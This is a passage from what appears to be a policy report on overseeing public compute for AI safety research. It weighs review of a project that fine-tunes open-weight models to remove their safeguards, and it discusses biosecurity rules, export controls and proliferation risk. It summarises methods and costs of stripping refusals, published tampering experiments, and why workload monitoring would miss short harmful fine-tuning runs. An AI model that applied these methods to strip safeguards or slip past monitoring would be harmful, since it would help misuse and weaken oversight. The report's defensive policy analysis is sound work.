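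This incident shows the problems that adding output checks late can cause. It can't establish how well the checks work, and they wouldn't stop someone from photographing a screen. UK Biobank closed the platform in April and planned a phased reopening from September, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Researchers at institutions that had done nothing wrong lost months of access. UK Biobank also has to ask researchers to delete data they downloaded under its older rules, with audits to check that they have. It can't recall the copies, and a computing programme would have the same problem with model weights.

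### Project B under a Five Safes review

Project B fine-tunes open-weight models to see whether their safeguards survive. A Five Safes review of it might go as follows.

| Part of the review | What reviewers would ask | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Does the test benefit the public, and would less capable models answer the question? | Approve, starting with small models |
| People | Who will handle the altered models, and do they know the risks? | Named users with hardware security keys; students work under a supervisor |
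| Setting | Could an altered model or its answers reach anyone else? | Machines with no outside connection; an open-weight model installed there grades the answers |
| Data | Do the starting materials add any danger? | No limit on models that are free to download; extra care with training data that contains hazardous technical detail |
| Outputs | Could someone rebuild the altered model from what leaves? | Release scores and analysis code; keep weights and harmful answers inside, then delete them |

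Reviewers would probably approve the project, since its questions are useful and its results are mostly numbers. They would have the most trouble with the outputs. After its data leak, UK Biobank planned to limit the size of the files researchers could export, according to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*. A complete model would easily exceed a limit like that. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a table of project B's roughly 7,600 trials would take up a few megabytes at most.

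The limit would miss smaller files that are just as useful to an attacker, so a checker would have to understand what each file was for. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can take up less than 100 megabytes. Anyone with the adapter can add it to the public model and get the altered version. Another technique suppresses refusals by removing a single direction from a model's activations. For a typical model with eight billion parameters, that direction is a list of about 4,000 numbers, which fits in 8 kilobytes.

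Statistical offices also know roughly what is in their records before they let anyone in, whereas Project B's team won't know what an altered model can do until it has altered and tested it. The review should therefore have a second stage, in which the team measures the model's dangerous abilities inside the secure environment and reviewers then decide whether to tighten or relax the conditions. If a weak model turned out to contain no hazardous knowledge, the team could take it out of the environment with few restrictions, much like an anonymised public file.

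Full accreditation would be out of proportion for the smallest tests. The roughly 360 trials for one small model would take about two days on eight GPUs, while accrediting a researcher would take three to five weeks, plus the panel's time. The team could also download the same model and run it on a rented machine, whereas people who want confidential tax records can't get them elsewhere. A programme could accredit people once for several years and reserve the panel for work on highly capable models, so most projects would need only an output check.

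### Which biology experiments trigger review

Oversight of dual-use research, which could help people do harm as well as good, starts from the experiment. The United States introduced a formal policy in 2012, after scientists made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. If a review found serious risks, officials could require a plan to reduce them. If milder measures weren't enough, officials could classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

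A companion policy in 2014 applied to work on 15 named pathogens, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. A list is easy to apply, but it misses dangerous work on anything that isn't on it. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, therefore looks at outcomes instead. It covers any experiment on a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and could:

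- make the agent more harmful;
- weaken immunity or vaccines against it;
- help it resist treatment or avoid detection;
- make it more stable or easier to spread;
- change which hosts or tissues it infects;
- make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent.

The government will not fund what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which seeks or achieves one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. Research that merely might produce such an outcome can still get funding after a review. The lead researcher first states in writing whether the definitions apply. If they might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits before applying. If an agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan that can change the experiment,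 restrict access to the laboratory or require the team to alert journals before submitting a paper.

A single federal body independent of the project then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides. The institution's committee checks the work at least once a year. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

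The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. Europe's ethics self-assessment would benefit from a similar audit, since it relies on applicants to recognise and admit a problem.

### Delays and gaps in the biology rules

The government took 441 days to issue the current policy, which President Trump ordered on May 5, 2025, one day before an earlier replacement policy was due to take effect. *Implementation Update* (2025), from NIH, the main American funder of medical research, promised the new policy within 120 days and paused dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was issued.

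The pause affected more than a few notorious experiments because the government, without a working review process, treated every potentially dangerous project as dangerous. Treatment Action Group, a tuberculosis and HIV advocacy group, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. Officials flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had tried to narrow the list by judging which projects were dangerous. NIH's leadership called that inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

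NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the pause on affected projects in place until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. The deadlines were November 2026 for the guidance and October 2026 for the review body.

Scientists also disagree about how strict the new policy will be. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought its implementation could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’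 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The policy's biggest gap is privately funded research. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report risky research that it funds from other sources, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. A team that used a public supercomputer to test whether an AI model designs dangerous organisms would therefore not breach the prohibition, but the policy would apply if the team proposed making one of them in a laboratory.

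There is little public evidence that this kind of oversight has prevented accidents or misuse, partly because of secrecy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the 2024 version an A minus but regretted that the government would not publish detailed information about risky projects. The new review body must at least publish an annual report on its recommendations. A computing programme that reviewed hazardous projects should also publish an annual report from the start, so that outsiders could see how often it refused projects and how long its reviews took.

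The outcome-based trigger would work well for AI, since applicants could state on a short form whether their project is likely to remove a model's safeguards or give it dangerous new abilities. Copying the ban would be a mistake, because it would prohibit project B, which aims to remove safeguards, even when the model was too weak to hurt anyone. Biologists can also usually say beforehand which trait of an organism they are trying to change, while a language model may gain or reveal abilities nobody was looking for. The duty to stop and report suits that uncertainty better than a ban. A programme could set a level of dangerous ability in advance and require any team whose model exceeded it to pause and call the reviewers.

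### Free time for open work

American national laboratories run telescopes' smaller cousins, such as X-ray sources and electron microscopes, as well as supercomputers, for outside users.

Department of Energy user facilities offer two kinds of contract. Access is free under a non-proprietary agreement, while a proprietary user pays the full cost, as SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022) explains. A company that pays can generally keep its data secret and own its inventions, according to the department's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*.

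Users have to choose between proprietary and non-proprietary research before they start. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* requires them to give notice of any proprietary research so that the laboratory can arrange a contract for it. Paying doesn't guarantee a place. *User Agreements*, from the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre in Berkeley, requires proprietary users to submit a proposal for peer review.

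Free access requires some paperwork and time, since a researcher's home institution must sign the contract before work begins. That could shut out researchers with no institution. Otherwise the arrangement seems popular, and nearly all user projects at the Molecular Foundry are non-proprietary. This suggests that open terms suit most scientists, though many would have published anyway. The high share of non-proprietary projects is not evidence about safety, because the two contracts separate projects by commercial secrecy, and either kind of project can produce a dangerous result.

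Project B fits neither contract neatly because its team has nothing to sell but wants to keep the altered weights private. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the team would pay about $23,000 for the whole project just because it was being careful. How much this matters depends on the wording of the free contract. The Molecular Foundry's version lets users publish all results, whereas *Sample Agreements*, an older summary of such contracts, describes a duty to publish.

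Under the *Proprietary User Agreement* at NERSC, a supercomputing centre, even a paying user must agree in advance on "a meaningful list" of results and data to make public. A free programme could solve the problem by requiring such a list from hazardous projects. Project B's list would include its scores, methods and analysis code, but not the altered weights. The team would then know, before using any computing time, what it had to publish.

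### Export controls and foreign researchers

Publication also affects who may work on a project. American export controls restrict some technology and software as well as physical goods. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. A university laboratory could therefore need a licence to share such material with one of its own doctoral students.

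Most academic research avoids this through an exclusion for fundamental research. A 1985 directive from President Reagan set the principle that the results of such research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification to control results that threatened national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover most civilian technology with military uses, now exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. The 2026 biology policy does not change these regulations.

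The exclusion covers what a project produces but not everything it uses, so a supercomputing centre still has to control any restricted software or technical data it gives to foreign users. The centre may also have its own security rules, which is why the NAIRR pilot asks for team members' citizenship when a team wants to use certain federal machines.

This system has spared universities a great deal of licensing, but it rests on the assumption that openness and safety go together, which does not hold for project B. The measurements qualify for the exclusion because the team will publish them. The altered weights may not qualify, because the team intends to keep them private. A programme that ordered the team to keep them private for security reasons could create the same difficulty. Publishing the weights would ease the export problem but increase the risk of misuse.

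The team would probably not need a licence to let most foreign colleagues handle a modified version of a model that is already public. But the government can impose controls on a model quickly, as it did with the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Project C has a related problem, because a university that gave a developer a veto over its conclusions might lose the exclusion for that work. A public programme could ask the Commerce Department for written advice on both situations, so that each small team didn't have to hire its own lawyer.

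## Whether public compute adds to proliferation risk

People can already rent a chip and download a model. How much more they could do with free computing time depends on the size of the award and on how much computing dangerous work requires.

### How much computing an award contains

The EU and California both use the computing that went into a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. They count floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

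The table converts British awards into operations, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for the whole award, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per GPU hour. The last column uses $3.92 an hour, the median on-demand price for an H100 in November 2026 (Sarı 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*).

| Award | GPU hours | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold | Cost to rent |
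|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14% | 0.014% | $39,200 |
| Smallest open access award | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | 0.07% | $196,000 |
| Largest open access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 2% | $5.5 million |
| Whole open access call | 8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 115% | 12% | $31.4 million |

The assumed speed is about 40% of the 16-bit speed Nvidia states for the H100, the GPU in each of Isambard-AI's GH200 units. That is realistic for a well-run project, since *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta achieved 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1. A public machine has done somewhat worse. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the largest version of the Swiss open model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million GPU hours on similar chips, or 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. At that speed, the whole British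 call would provide 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold.

The call's 8 million hours would be split among at least six projects, even if each received the maximum, so no single team could use them all. A team with all of Isambard-AI to itself would still need about 53 days to reach the EU threshold and almost a year and a half to reach California's.

The largest awards are still big enough to build a useful model from scratch. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Lucie, a language model with seven billion parameters, took 574,564 GPU hours on France's public Jean Zay supercomputer. The largest British award is enough for two such models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Switzerland has allocated 9 million GPU hours to the Apertus project over its lifetime.

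These thresholds are a poor guide to the risk from fine-tuning, because a team that starts from an open-weight model can skip pretraining, which takes most of the compute. The smallest award in the table provides far more compute than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals.

### What a malicious user would save

Rental prices vary a lot. Sarı's median for reserved H100s is $3.26 an hour, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market-wide price of $2.82. At $2.82 an hour, the largest Gateway award is worth about $28,000 and the largest open access award about $3.9 million.

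A Gateway award spread over three months equals fewer than five chips running constantly. A criminal could rent five chips without describing a project to a government funder or naming an employer, so applying would save little money and leave a record. The saving would matter more to someone who already had a university post but no budget.

Large awards are harder to replace with rented compute. Using 1.4 million hours in six months takes about 320 chips running day and night. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and in November Sarı found only 30% of H100 listings marked as available. A malicious group with several million dollars might therefore struggle to rent a large cluster at short notice. To win an award instead, it would have to get a false proposal past peer reviewers, backed by an academic at lecturer level or an established organisation.

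### What it costs to remove safeguards

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using the company's own fine-tuning service. The same attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have since fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download one.

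A determined attacker might also try to make a model better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on GPU time but could not build such a model from scratch. A million dollars buys about 255,000 GPU hours at Sarı's price, so the largest British award would exceed the minimum budget in this scenario.

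The team first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version on specialist biology data with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology version beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The hacking version improved very little, and no model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached its "High" risk level.

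OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. It also didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them. Open models also start from a much higher level than they did in 2025, as the House committees' report on Zhipu's newest model suggests. Still, the experiment shows that a large budget added fairly little to what gpt-oss could already do. If that holds for newer models, most of the danger comes from the free download rather than from the computing time.

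Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Attempts to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model have tended to hide it instead, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and their stricter filter removed every document that contained several terms linked to dangerous biology, 8% to 9% of the total. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

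The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The filter didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning. The models were also small, and the tests of their knowledge used fairly harmless multiple-choice questions.

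Researchers now dispute how durable this kind of filter is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such filtering may add little or no resistance against an attacker who adapts.

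In this work, the attack data cost far more than the compute. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $157 to rent, and a single run cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark and datasets they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make. They expect good data to be the attacker's main bottleneck, which a free compute allocation would not relieve.

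Defence needs far more compute than attack. Training each filtered model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or almost 16,000 GPU hours at the speed assumed above. One attack run took about ten GPU hours. Public compute therefore matters much more to people developing safeguards than to people trying to break them.

Public compute also helps researchers test safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues credit Isambard, a British public computing cluster, with enabling their tampering experiments, which closely resemble project B. Their work shows that a public cluster can host such experiments, although theirs was not a typical small academic team, since several members worked for the AI Security Institute.

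### Biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new molecules, and the same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Public programmes are encouraging this kind of research. Britain's open access call included engineering biology among its six priorities, and the biological data network ELIXIR-UK advertised the call under the title *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. The smallest award in that call provided enough compute to train a model with seven billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion units of sequence.

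These models continue sequences and don't hold conversations, so they generally have no refusal behavior to remove. The main safeguard is to leave certain organisms out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

Researchers are testing whether such gaps last. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out three tests for the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 after fine-tuning on viral sequences. They measure how well it models such sequences in general, predicts the effects of mutations, and predicts virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* fine-tunes protein models trained on filtered data on the excluded data, estimates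 the resources needed to recover the lost ability, and checks predictions about mutations against 45 sets of measurements.

A free compute allocation would probably be worth more to an attacker building a model trained on viral sequences than to one building a language model. Scientific databases already publish huge numbers of these sequences, so the attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to write the training data. Computing time and skill would therefore make up a larger share of the cost.

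Someone who used a capable biological model to design a weapon would still have to make the organism in a laboratory, and many designs that look good on a computer would fail. Public health researchers also need models trained on viral data, for instance to predict which variants a vaccine won't protect against. A ban on viral data would stop that work as well.

The rules for biology largely don't cover this kind of project, because the American policy on dangerous pathogen research leaves out most purely computational work. A computing programme could fill the gap by adding one question to its form, asking whether a project will train a model on data that earlier developers deliberately excluded. If so, a biosecurity specialist should read the proposal. In the British call, that job fell to the applicants reviewing the proposal, who were not necessarily biosecurity specialists.

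### Misused hours and stolen models

A public compute programme could add to proliferation risk if users misuse their computing hours, teams release hazardous results, or someone steals or leaks models.

People have misused public supercomputers. In 2014 the National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-funded computing time to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. In May 2020, intruders with stolen logins broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries, and investigators linked some of the attacks to cryptocurrency mining. Users lost access to some of the machines, including Edinburgh's ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer.

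Neither case involved dangerous AI. It is much harder to tell whether anyone has used a public allocation to build a dangerous model, because teams write their own progress reports and ten hours of harmful fine-tuning looks much like ten hours of ordinary research. Even a complete list of known incidents would probably miss such a project.

The two cases suggest who is likely to misuse an allocation. The bitcoin miner was an insider who wanted something computing time could produce directly, and the 2020 intruders never applied for access. Stricter application questions would probably not have stopped either.

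Theft matters only if there is something on the machine worth stealing. An ordinary open-weight model isn't, because a thief can download it legally. The more valuable targets are:

- unreleased models that startups train with free government hours;
- altered models and hazardous datasets that safety teams have agreed to keep private;
- logins for closed models without safeguards, if a programme ever obtains them.

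The startups' models are probably the most attractive to thieves, since some of the companies using Sovereign AI's free compute hours are building what the fund calls frontier models. Project B's altered weights are worth much less to a thief, because anyone who could break into a supercomputer could probably make similar weights for $50.

Keeping a result private also creates a risk, because a team that doesn't publish its weights has to store them somewhere. If the weights take little compute to recreate, the safest course is to delete them when the project ends and keep only a record of how the team made them.

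### Whether compulsory publication is the largest risk

There is a good argument that the American pilot's open-results rule, which makes no exception for hazardous work, is the most dangerous term in any of the programmes. A misused allocation helps one person or group, and outsiders can get an unpublished model only by stealing it. But once a team posts a hazardous model online, anyone can use it without applying for access, and nobody can recall the copies.

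The harm from compulsory publication depends on what the release adds. One more version of Llama with its refusals removed adds almost nothing, given the thousands already available. Releases that would be expensive to recreate are more worrying, such as training data written by experts, a biological model whose missing knowledge of viruses has been restored, or an attack that works on many different models. Very few publicly funded projects will produce anything like this, but for those that do, compulsory publication is probably the largest of the three risks. It poses no risk for a project like A.

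Secrecy also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight risks needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. The dispute over *Deep Ignorance* supports this argument. O'Brien and colleagues released the paper's models and code, which let Rosati and colleagues run their own attacks on the same models and question the main result. If the models had stayed private, other developers might have relied on a safeguard that was weaker than it looked.

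O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed. This didn't prevent the later tests, and it avoided distributing a ready-made collection of text about dangerous biology. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI withheld more. They described their training only in general terms and did not release the altered models, so outsiders cannot directly check the scores that helped justify releasing gpt-oss. This is a loss, but a smaller one than the risk of publishing a model deliberately tuned for biological threats.

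Both cases suggest that a narrow exception can work. SB 53 lets AI developers remove details from their published safety documents to protect public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A computing programme could adopt this wording for research results. Project B's team would then have to state that it had withheld the altered weights and explain why. The five-year rule shouldn't apply to the weights, since storing them would risk theft.

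Someone outside the team should approve each exception. Otherwise a team could use one to hide an embarrassing result or to save a valuable one for a startup. For new attack methods, any delay should have a fixed limit, as in the safe-harbour proposal, because other defenders can't test their models against an attack they have never seen.

### Matching controls to the risks

The four most obvious controls work on different risks, and none of them covers all three.

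| Control | Misused hours | Hazardous releases | Theft and leaks | Burden on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Deter outsiders, but rarely insiders | No effect | Make stolen logins harder to use | Low for university staff, high for independent researchers |
| Workload monitoring | Catches large diversions, misses short fine-tuning runs | No effect | May reveal unusual downloads | Low for usage records, high if staff read prompts and outputs |
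| Output review | Little effect | Strong | Catches exports through the official route | Moderate for project B, negligible for project A |
| Staged release | No effect | Strong for new models | Reduces the number of copies at first | Delay, and the cost of hosting the model |

Identity checks would be more useful if they continued after the award. Applicants to the British open access call already name everyone who will use the machine, but that would not stop someone from borrowing a registered colleague's login, as happened at UK Biobank. A hardware key for each user would make that harder. Independent researchers need another way to prove who they are, such as a sponsoring organisation, or the programme will lose some of the people it was meant to help.

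**Workload monitoring** can be useful even if it is crude. An operator can see how many chips a team is using and for how long, which should be enough to notice a secret attempt to train a large model. The open access call also sets usage quotas to share the machine fairly, and these limit how much an intruder could use before someone noticed. The attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models took 34 GPU hours in total, about a third of 1% of a Gateway award, so neither monitoring nor quotas would catch a similar attack.

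Operators could look for such attacks by reading what users type and what their models produce, but the harm to safety research would outweigh the benefit. A malicious user could avoid the monitoring by renting a chip instead. Project B produces harmful text by design, so its team would constantly trigger alerts, and a team with a secret test set would have to show its questions to the operator's staff.

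Output review, which statistical offices have used for years, is the measure best suited to preventing hazardous releases. Reviewers should focus on the results that would cost an outsider the most to recreate. A small dataset written by virologists therefore deserves more attention than a very large file of altered Llama weights.

**Staged release** suits new models better than modified copies of existing ones. Casper and colleagues describe it as a way for developers to try partial access before a full release, so they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. A team with a new biological model could first let a few vetted laboratories query it, then decide whether to publish the weights. Hosting the model in the meantime may cost more than a university group can afford, so a programme that asks for staged release should provide the computing time.
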